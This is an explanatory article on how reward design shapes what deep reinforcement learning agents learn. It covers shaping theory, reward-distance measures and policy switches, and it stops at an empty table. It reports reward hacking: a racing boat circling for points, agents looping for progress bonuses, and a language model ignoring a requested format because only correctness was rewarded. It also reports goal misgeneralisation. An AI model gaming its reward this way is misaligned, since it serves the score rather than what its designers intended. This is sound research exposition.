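# Reward specification sensitivity in deep reinforcement learning

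## Reward functions, learned policies and sample efficiency

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring what happens. After each step, a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, and training adjusts the agent to maximise the total. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions or estimates how good they are. Someone has to write the reward function, and one that looks sensible can still train the wrong behaviour.

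The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the developers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead learned to circle in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It scored about 20 percent more than human players did, despite catching fire and ramming other boats, so the fault was in the reward rather than the learning.

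### A small worked example

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example with a good state and a bad state. In the good state, the agent can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to the bad state. Abstaining gives no reward and leaves the agent in the good state.

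The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ to the power k. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return. Suppose that entering the bad state lowers the return by a total of 2.244. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "never eat", and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent never eats afterwards, abstaining now has a Q-value of 0, and eating once has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × ½ × (−2.244), or about −0.01. So abstaining is optimal. The action gap, which is the difference in Q-value between the best and second-best actions, is about 0.01.

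Bellemare and colleagues point out that an error in the estimated Q-values about as large as this small gap can lead the agent to eat at every opportunity, which is the worst policy available. Raising the reward for cake from 1 to 1.02 has the same effect on behaviour, but makes eating optimal. Under the original reward, always eating lowers the return by only about 0.02, so the agent looks more fragile when judged by its actions than by its return.

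### How rewards become updates

An agent normally isn't given the environment's probabilities, so it has to learn from the steps it takes. Value-based methods learn Q-values and then choose the action with the highest one. The standard deep version is the Deep Q-Network (DQN). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a DQN trained to play video games from the raw screen image. DQN stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and draws old records at random for training. For each record it computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the network's current estimate of the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It then moves its estimate for the action taken towards that target. A reward therefore changes the estimated value of the action just before it directly, but changes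 the values of earlier actions only over many updates. Errors in the estimates spread to earlier actions in the same way. Later versions compute the target from a frozen copy of the network that is periodically refreshed, but taking the maximum over noisy estimates still tends to give values that are too high.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The most familiar is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic, a network that estimates the expected return V(s) from each state. After a step, the quantity r + γV(s′) − V(s) measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. PPO adds up these differences over the following steps, with shrinking weights, to get the action's "advantage". It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely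 and the others less likely. Because it reuses each batch of experience several times, it also removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20 percent from its old value. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, using the same rewards. The negative average was due to one task on which the version without the limit ended far below random.

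### Task metric, budget and seed

The task metric is the measure of success that the designer cares about, and it can differ from the training reward. For a robot that should lift a cube and hold it for two seconds, the metric might be the share of test episodes in which it succeeds, while the reward might add up separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding. Mnih and colleagues judged DQN on the real game scores but trained it on rewards clipped to +1, 0 or −1, so that the same hyperparameters would work for every game. They accepted that the agent could then no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

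The usual reason not to train directly on the task metric, given in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), is that a score of 1 for success and 0 otherwise can be very hard to learn from. Designers therefore add hints along the way (reward shaping) or train on a stand-in (a proxy reward). Booth and colleagues write the learned policy as depending on the reward function and the "solver", meaning the algorithm and its settings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) formulates the designer's problem as finding the reward R that maximises E[F(A(R))], where A is the training procedure and F is the score of the resulting policy. A reward function therefore has a task score only in combination with an algorithm, an environment and an amount of training.

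The metric can be faulty too. On simulated humanoid tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that 9 of 67 policies earned over 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward. Human raters judged all nine to move unnaturally, though there were only two raters, both authors of the paper. Stronger evidence comes from two hand-scripted policies that reached comparable scores by hopping backwards and by rocking in place.

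The training budget is the amount of interaction with the environment that training may use. It can refer to a single run or to a whole search. For example, testing fifty candidate rewards for a million steps each uses fifty million steps. Sample efficiency is how much performance an algorithm gains from a given number of steps. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, measure it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps per game, or roughly two hours of human play. They rescale scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, then average over the middle half of the runs. BBF, a value-based agent with a large network, scored 0.84. Widening its network to about five times as many parameters lowered the score to 0.72, while averaging the Q-values of five learners of the original size raised it to 0.96. The games' rewards were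 the same throughout. The five learners took about eight times as much computation as BBF, so better sample efficiency can require more computation.

Results also depend on chance, through the network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory actions and random events in the environment. A number called the seed fixes these for each run, so comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much results vary by chance. Feigenbaum and colleagues used five seeds per game, and Schulman and colleagues used three per robot task. Booth and colleagues usually trained ten agents per setting, and for the reward functions whose results differed most, they ran 1,000 further trials to check that the difference was real. Few deep-learning experiments could run that many trials. With only three seeds, a modest difference between two reward functions may be due to chance.

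### Three meanings of sensitivity

"Sensitivity to the reward" can mean that changing the reward function changes the optimal policy, the policy an algorithm learns within its training budget, or only the speed of learning.

Whether the optimal policy changes depends on the decision process, not on the learning algorithm. In the boat race, for example, DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as having changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. More training would not have helped, and a better algorithm would probably have learned to circle in the lagoon sooner.

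Most experiments measure what an algorithm learns within a fixed training budget, which may differ from the reward's optimal policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka, a method in which a language model writes reward functions as computer code. The model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the check for errors, and PPO trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89 percent of the time and the worst never did. The spread is striking, but it comes from a single round, so luck may account for part of it. The result also doesn't show why the worst policy failed. Its reward may have had the wrong optimal policy, or it may have had the right one but needed more steps, perhaps five million.

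Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in the end can still differ in how quickly an agent learns it. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. Only about 5,000 of them made the intended policy optimal. The researchers ran Q-learning, the table-based algorithm that DQN extends, for 10,000 steps on each of these and counted how often the agent's preferred action was the intended one. The counts differed widely.

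Another of their experiments helps explain why. An agent starts at one end of a row of 60 states and has to walk to the other. Either a reward of +1 at the goal or a penalty of −1 for every step makes "keep walking right" optimal. But with γ at 0.95, the +1 is worth only about 0.05 at the start, and one wasted step loses a twentieth of that, so the action gap is 0.0024. Under the step penalty the gap is 0.0485, about 20 times larger, and under the two combined it is 0.0509. Q-learning was faster with the penalty than with the goal reward, and about as fast with the combination as with the penalty alone. The gap is probably not the whole reason. When all estimates start at zero, penalties also steer the agent away from actions it has already tried, whereas under the goal reward it moves at random until it first reaches the goal. Booth and colleagues caution that fast learning may depend on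 the pairing of a reward with an algorithm and its settings, and Sowerby and colleagues tested mostly one algorithm.

When the training budget runs out, a difference in learning speed becomes a difference in the learned policy. The same effect appears when comparing algorithms. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games and its closest rival, ACER, won 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes of the same runs, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. With a simulator, one can train for longer to see whether the performance gap between agents trained on two rewards closes. If it does, the reward affected only learning speed. If it does not, the optimal policies may differ, or the algorithm may be stuck. When data is limited, this test is not possible, and a reward that only slows learning can look the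 same as one that leads to the wrong policy.

### Changed observations and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also misbehave when its reward function is unchanged. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that gained reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost reward for visiting them out of order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. This failure shows sensitivity to perturbed observations, since the agent lost its competence when its input changed. When the researchers instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and accumulated penalties, even though the reward had been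 correct throughout and the agent could see its losses.

That second failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced it in CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent mostly ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned identical rewards in every training level, so no amount of training on those levels could have distinguished the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

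The boat earned a high reward in the game it had trained on but did badly by the designers' standard, so the reward was at fault. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, earned its reward in training and stopped earning it only when the setting changed.

When several goals fit the training data, it is still hard to predict which one an agent will learn. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape tended to matter more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, training most of them on one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Features of the earlier goal still had some influence after the second round of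 training, even when the new goal did not share them. Two agents that finish training on the same reward can therefore head for different objects in a new maze because their earlier training differed.

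## Reward changes that leave the best policy unchanged

Some changes to a reward function provably leave its optimal policy unchanged. The simplest is multiplying every reward by a positive constant. If every reward triples, every policy's return also triples, so the best policy stays the same.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent maximises return and nothing else. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms also use entropy regularisation, a training term that rewards randomness in the policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the best policy under this combined objective depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 1. With an entropy weight of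 1, its best policy picks the better action 73 percent of the time. If the rewards grow tenfold and the weight stays the same, its best policy picks that action more than 99.99 percent of the time.

Adding something to the reward, as designers do to give an agent hints along the way, needs more care than multiplying it.

### Why progress bonuses fail

The obvious addition to a reward is a bonus for progress. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example with a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal at the end of the row gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so rolling forward and back again gives a total of 1. An agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than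 the 100 for reaching the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem in a much harder task, where an agent had to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that their first experiments rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise moving away from it. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar failure in robot soccer. A robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball "vibrates" against it to touch it again and again, and never tries to score.

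In Klassen's example, the remedy is to subtract 3 from the reward for each step away from the goal. Rolling forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, usually higher for states that seem closer to success. The agent then receives an extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

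F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is harmless, take an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Discounted back to the start, its three shaping rewards are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N steps, this telescoping sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), whatever path the agent took to s_N. If the task never ends, and if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The added rewards therefore change the return of every path from a given state by the same amount. Every policy's expected return from that state also changes by this amount, even when chance affects the path.

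The same argument works from any state. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the action gap stays the same. Klassen points out that this is true for any policy, not only the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

The proof does not require Φ to be sensible, which makes the method attractive when the hints are unreliable. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, the potential comes from models that interpret images and text. The guarantee also holds if the potential changes during training. Not every extension preserves it, however. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers proposed a way to convert any bonus into potential-based form in 2015, but others showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy.

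*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that individual steps of a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent stands still in a state with a potential of −10. Each step earns it 0.99 × (−10) + 10, or 0.1, and the discounted total over an endless run is 10. Walking to a goal with a potential of 0 also earns a discounted total of 10 in shaping rewards, so standing still has no advantage.

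### The condition at the end of an episode

When an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, and it depends on where the agent finishes, and so on its behaviour. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals that both end the episode. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first goal and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent should prefer the second goal, but the shaped reward is higher for the first for any γ above about 0.1.

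Setting Φ to zero wherever an episode stops solves the problem. The shaped rewards in the example are then 0 and 100, as in the original task. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but that only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the two goals can also have different potentials. Ng and colleagues had required the shaping rewards to be undefined in goal states, but Grześ points out that the potential of those states still matters because it is part of the reward for the step that leads into them.

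The potential must also be zero when a time limit ends an episode. If a state is the last one in one episode and an ordinary state in another, its potential has to be zero only in the first. Missing this is less serious in long episodes because of discounting. With γ at 0.99, a non-zero final potential at step 324 changes the return by only about 4 percent of that potential.

A convenient potential is zero at the goal and negative elsewhere. Klassen describes a grid in which Ng and colleagues tested shaping. Attempted moves succeeded 80 percent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed.

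### Adding a constant to every step

Adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy if the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts, even though the constant favours no state or action.

In a task where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, with γ = 0.99, adding a bonus c to every step can make never finishing the better choice. An agent that never finishes collects c + 0.99c + 0.99²c + … = c/(1 − 0.99) = 100c, while an agent one step from the goal gets 1 + c by finishing. Never finishing is therefore better when 100c > 1 + c, or c > 1/99 (about 0.01). The threshold is the same from further away, because an agent n steps from the goal gains γⁿ⁻¹(1 − 99c) by finishing instead of never finishing, and n changes the size of that gain but not its sign.

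A small penalty can be just as damaging if the agent can end the episode without reaching the goal. Suppose the agent is 50 steps from the goal and next to a pit that ends the episode with no reward. With a penalty p on every step, jumping into the pit has a return of −p, and walking to the goal has a return of about 0.61 − 39.5p. If p is above about 0.016, the optimal policy is to jump.

This is consistent with the theorem about shaping, because adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to shaping only if the task never ends. In that case, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, adding c is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the potential is −1, and each step earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01. If the episode can end, the potential has to be zero at the end, so shaping would give a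 reward of 0 − (−1) = 1 on the last step. That reward makes up for the later bonuses the agent forgoes by finishing. Adding a constant gives only 0.01 on the last step, so the agent loses those bonuses if it finishes.

Adding a constant to every reward is safe in general only when behaviour cannot change the length of an episode. If every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, for example, every policy collects the same extra amount. Even then, the constant can make learning harder because the value network has to estimate how much time is left, as Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) observe in *Return-based Scaling*.

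### Harmless in one environment or in all of them

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of addition to the reward that is sure to preserve the optimal policy when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Any other kind makes a different policy optimal for some combination of environment and original reward.

In a particular environment, many more changes leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a designer can lower the reward for an action that was already a mistake. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed that these are exactly the changes that keep the same set of optimal actions in each state.

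They also describe a change that only redistributes a reward across random outcomes. In the cake example from the previous section, eating gave a reward of 1 and had a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to the bad state. A reward of 2 when the agent avoids the bad state and 0 when it doesn't has the same average, so all the Q-values stay the same. But if the chance of reaching the bad state rose to 90%, the average would fall to 0.2, while the original reward would still be 1. Two rewards that are equivalent in a simulator may therefore not be equivalent on a real robot, where the odds may differ.

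### Measuring the distance between rewards

The size of the per-step differences between two reward functions does not reliably show whether they have the same optimal policy. In the goal task above, bonuses of 0.009 and 0.011 differ by only 0.002 per step, but the optimal policy finishes under the first and never finishes under the second. A potential in the thousands can change every reward by a large amount and leave the optimal policy unchanged.

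*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that a measure of distance between reward functions must remove differences that don't affect how they rank policies before comparing them. Multiplying a reward function R by a million moves it very far from R without changing how it ranks policies. Multiplying R by 0.000001 and by −0.000001 gives two functions that are almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

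Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It works in two stages. The first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. This cancels any shaping. If a designer raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for every step out of s falls by 1. But the average reward for leaving s also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts that average, so the result stays the same. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and it can never exceed 1.

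Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between reward functions on a small grid. A sparse reward and a dense one that looked quite different had a distance of 0, because the dense reward was a rescaled and shaped version of the sparse one. Two others, called Path and Cliff, had a distance of 0.27, even though they had the same optimal policy when every move succeeded. The difference matters once the agent can slip, because under Cliff it is then better to take a detour with a penalty of 1 than to risk a fall with a penalty of 4. Training an agent on each reward in the grid without slipping would not have revealed this difference.

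They also proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the return lost under one reward by following the policy that is optimal for the other. The limit is loose. When γ is 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the typical size of the rewards, so it is informative only for small distances.

Their experiment in a simulated maze is more encouraging. They trained agents on four reward functions that other algorithms had learned from data, using nine seeds for each. Two of these rewards had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and the agents trained on them scored about −5.5 on it, close to the −5.2 of agents trained directly on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −27 and −31.

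The choice of steps can make these comparisons misleading. Gleave and colleagues designed a fifth reward, Mirage, that matched the true one except near a remote state, where it gave a larger reward than at the goal. The distance was only 0.017, smaller than for any of the learned rewards, when measured on the steps of a randomly moving agent, which seldom got that far. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30. When they used a mix of random and expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.40. A low distance is therefore weak evidence if the data leaves out the states that a trained agent will seek out. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage also pairs states at random, so it queries learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where their values may be inaccurate.

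STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) compares two rewards using the environment's actual transitions. It first removes the effects of shaping and of redistributing reward among chance outcomes. One way to do this is to fix any policy, compute its expected return V(s) from each state, and replace R with the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. STARC then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two. That distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. This is stricter than having the same optimal policy, since two rewards can share a best policy but have different second-best policies.

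Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and that a large distance guarantees high regret for some choice between policies. They measure regret as a share of the range between the best and worst attainable returns. They criticise EPIC for measuring it relative to the size of the rewards, because when rewards are large at every step but policies hardly differ in return, even the worst policy appears to have low regret. Gleave and colleagues had already shown that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. For example, if each step leads to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies may be equally good under any reward. STARC has a lower bound because it is defined for one specific environment, so EPIC is the more natural choice when the final environment is unknown.

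In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. STARC did less well on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where the distance has to be estimated from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between the original reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a truly different reward, which added a second target, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were too noisy to confirm that the shaped reward was equivalent to the original.

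### Optimal policies and finite training runs

These theorems cover optimal policies and the ranking of policies by return, but do not cover what an algorithm will have learned when its training budget runs out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that practical algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, and suggest preserving the whole ranking of policies to be safe. But potential-based shaping preserves this ranking and can still change what an agent learns.

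Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that learns Q-values with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). Shaping therefore amounts to a different starting point, which may stop mattering with enough training but can decide the result of a short run. A good potential gives the agent a head start, but Parr notes that a bad one can slow learning and waste exploration.

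In the row of 60 states from the previous section, Q-learning learned faster with a reward of −1 per step than with a reward of 1 at the goal, even though the two rewards rank all policies identically. To turn the goal reward into the step penalty, we can multiply it by 19 and add shaping with a potential of 0 at the goal and 20 everywhere else. With γ at 0.95, each ordinary step then gives 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1, and the last step gives 19 − 20 = −1.

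Shaping can even mislead an agent early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that the largest distance is 1. Lava and goal both end the episode, so both have a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, the best forward step earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, but a step into the lava earns 0.5. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards have the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so only the task's own reward distinguishes the two outcomes. An agent that has never reached the goal has not yet learned what rewards follow the next step, so its early updates may favour the lava.

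## Why the best policy can switch after a small reward change

Rescaling and shaping don't change the best policy, but other reward changes can, even when they are tiny. As a designer slowly raises a penalty, the optimal policy often stays the same over a range of values and then changes completely at the next small increase.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, explains this switch with the reward-policy map, which takes each reward function to its optimal policy. The reward function determines the optimal Q-values, and the optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. A small reward change moves the Q-values only a little, but when two actions have nearly equal Q-values, that can be enough to change which action the policy takes.

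### Smooth values and sudden choices

Let ‖ΔR‖ be the largest change to any single reward. The return of a fixed policy then changes by at most

‖ΔR‖ + γ‖ΔR‖ + γ²‖ΔR‖ + … = ‖ΔR‖/(1 − γ).

An optimal Q-value is the highest return that any policy can reach after a given action. If no policy's return changes by more than ‖ΔR‖/(1 − γ), the highest return can't either. This is a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the optimal Q-value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the reward change. The multiple, 1/(1 − γ), is 20 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

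An arbitrarily small change in reward can change which action has the highest Q-value. Suppose two actions tie for the highest Q-value in some state and the policy takes the first. Xu adds a small amount ε to the Q-value of the second and works backwards to a reward function that produces the new Q-values. The reward for an action must equal its Q-value minus γ times the expected highest Q-value in the next state, so no reward changes by more than (1 + γ)ε. However small ε is, the second action is now the only optimal one in that state, so the policy has to switch to it.

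Randomising between tied actions does not prevent the jump. If a policy spreads its choices evenly over m tied actions, the same change leaves all of the probability on one of them. This shifts half of the probability when m is 2 and 90 percent when m is 10.

A small change cannot make a clearly inferior action optimal, however. In a state with action gap g, the change can at worst lower the best action's Q-value by ‖ΔR‖/(1 − γ) and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The best action therefore stays best as long as

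‖ΔR‖ < (1 − γ) × g/2.

Using the smallest gap across all states gives a safe radius for the whole policy. If that gap is 1 and γ is 0.95, no reward change smaller than 0.025 can alter the optimal action in any state. If two actions tie for best in some state, the gap and the safe radius are both zero.

When states vary continuously, the smallest gap is often zero too, but the consequences are milder. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, describes an optimal policy as dividing the state space into regions, each with its own best action. If Q-values vary smoothly, the best actions of two neighbouring regions tie on their shared boundary, and a small reward change usually just moves that boundary. For example, a filling station that reorders fuel when its tank falls below 4,000 litres might reorder below 4,050 instead, which changes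 the decision only for levels between the two.

### Two routes

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two routes. The short route gives a reward of 10 after 5 steps, and the long route gives a reward of 12 after 8 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the returns are 10 × 0.95⁵ = 7.738 and 12 × 0.95⁸ = 7.961, so the long route is better by 0.223.

The designer now subtracts a penalty p from the reward on every step to encourage speed. After discounting, five penalties reduce the return by 4.524p and eight reduce it by 6.732p, so the long route loses 2.207p more. It stays optimal until this loss exceeds 0.223, its advantage without the penalty, at p ≈ 0.101. With a penalty of 0.100, the returns are 7.285 for the short route and 7.288 for the long one. With a penalty of 0.102, they are 7.276 and 7.274, and the optimal policy takes the short route every time.

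The safe radius in this example is 0.05 × 0.223/2, or about 0.0056, which is 18 times smaller than the penalty that causes the switch. The radius is this small because it has to cover the worst case, where a change forever raises every reward after one choice and lowers every reward after the other. A step penalty lowers the rewards on both routes, so most of its effect cancels out. If the designer raised the reward for each step of the short route and lowered it for each step of the long one, a change of about 0.02 would cause the switch.

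### How common ties are

Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, argue that sudden switches in the best policy are usually sparse. They describe a grid in which the reward is c times the agent's horizontal position, so the agent should go right when c is positive and left when it is negative. Raising c from 0.001 to 5 doesn't change the best policy, but lowering it from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses it. They accept that one can contrive problems with many more jumps, but report that they have not seen this in practice.

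Designers often write rewards that make two returns equal, though such ties rarely occur by chance. If a language model gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, every line of reasoning that ends in the correct answer earns the same reward. Xu argues that such rewards make ties widespread.

This argument fits poorly with discounting, which Xu's theorems assume. With γ below 1, a short correct answer has a higher return than a long one. The two tie without discounting, but then the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the bound on Q-value changes becomes infinite. If answers have at most N steps, N can replace that factor, and the Q-values change by at most N‖ΔR‖.

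### What a switch costs

A switch near a tie costs little by the reward's own measure. Suppose the training reward differs from the true reward by at most ε in every state and for every action. Any policy's return then differs by at most ε/(1 − γ) between the two rewards. Compare the policy that is optimal for the training reward with the one that is truly optimal:

- Moving from the true reward to the training reward lowers the return of the truly optimal policy by at most ε/(1 − γ).
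- Under the training reward, the trained policy does at least as well as the truly optimal one.
- Moving back to the true reward lowers the return of the trained policy by at most ε/(1 − γ).

The trained policy therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true return. If the true reward in the example has no step penalty and the training reward has a penalty of 0.102, this limit is 4.08, but the actual loss is 0.223, or about 3 percent. If the true penalty is 0.100, the loss is 0.0025, although the agent still takes the wrong route every time. An algorithm that learns from samples would need a great many to distinguish routes with such similar returns.

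The bound requires the error to be small everywhere, not only on average.

The harm can also be large if the reward omits something important. Suppose the short route runs through a playground and the reward ignores this. Raising the penalty from 0.100 to 0.102 barely affects the return, but it sends a robot through the playground on every trip. The bound still holds if the true reward includes the danger to children, but ε is then the size of that danger rather than 0.102.

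Xu formalises this by writing the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. Suppose an agent's policy is optimal for the training reward, but the agent reaches a state where another equally optimal action would do better on the missing part. Its policy is then not optimal for the true reward. Xu calls such an agent a "clever slacker". An example is a language model that answers correctly but ignores the requested format because the reward covers only correctness.

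The same sensitivity can be useful. Xu also proves that when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small reward change can make either of them strictly better, so a small bonus for the requested format can break the tie in favor of that format.

### Smoothing the map

Regularisation can replace the jump with a gradual change. In language-model training, the usual method is to penalise KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref. The reference is typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a choice between complete answers, training then maximises

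E[R] − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative to zero for each answer y:

R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

*Advantage Matching* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for multi-step decisions and notes that the best policy is unique whenever β is above zero. Entropy regularisation is the special case where the reference policy gives every action the same probability. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had found policies of this form by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered them.

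For two answers, dividing one probability by the other removes the unknown constant:

log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

The left side is the log-odds of the two answers. If the difference between their rewards changes by some amount, the log-odds shift by that amount divided by β. Suppose β is 0.1, the reference model gives both answers the same probability, and their rewards are equal. The best policy then picks each answer half of the time. Raising one reward by 0.01 increases that answer's share to 52.5 percent. With β at 0.001, the same increase raises it to more than 99.99 percent, so the change is again almost a jump.

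If the reference model is nine times as likely to give one answer as another and both earn the same reward, the KL penalty keeps that ratio in the best policy. With β at 0.1, the less likely answer needs a reward about 0.22 higher than the other's to become equally likely.

Entropy regularisation with a weight of 0.1 has this effect on the choice of route:

| Step penalty | Return, short route | Return, long route | Optimal route without entropy term | Probability of long route with entropy term |
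|---|---|---|---|---|
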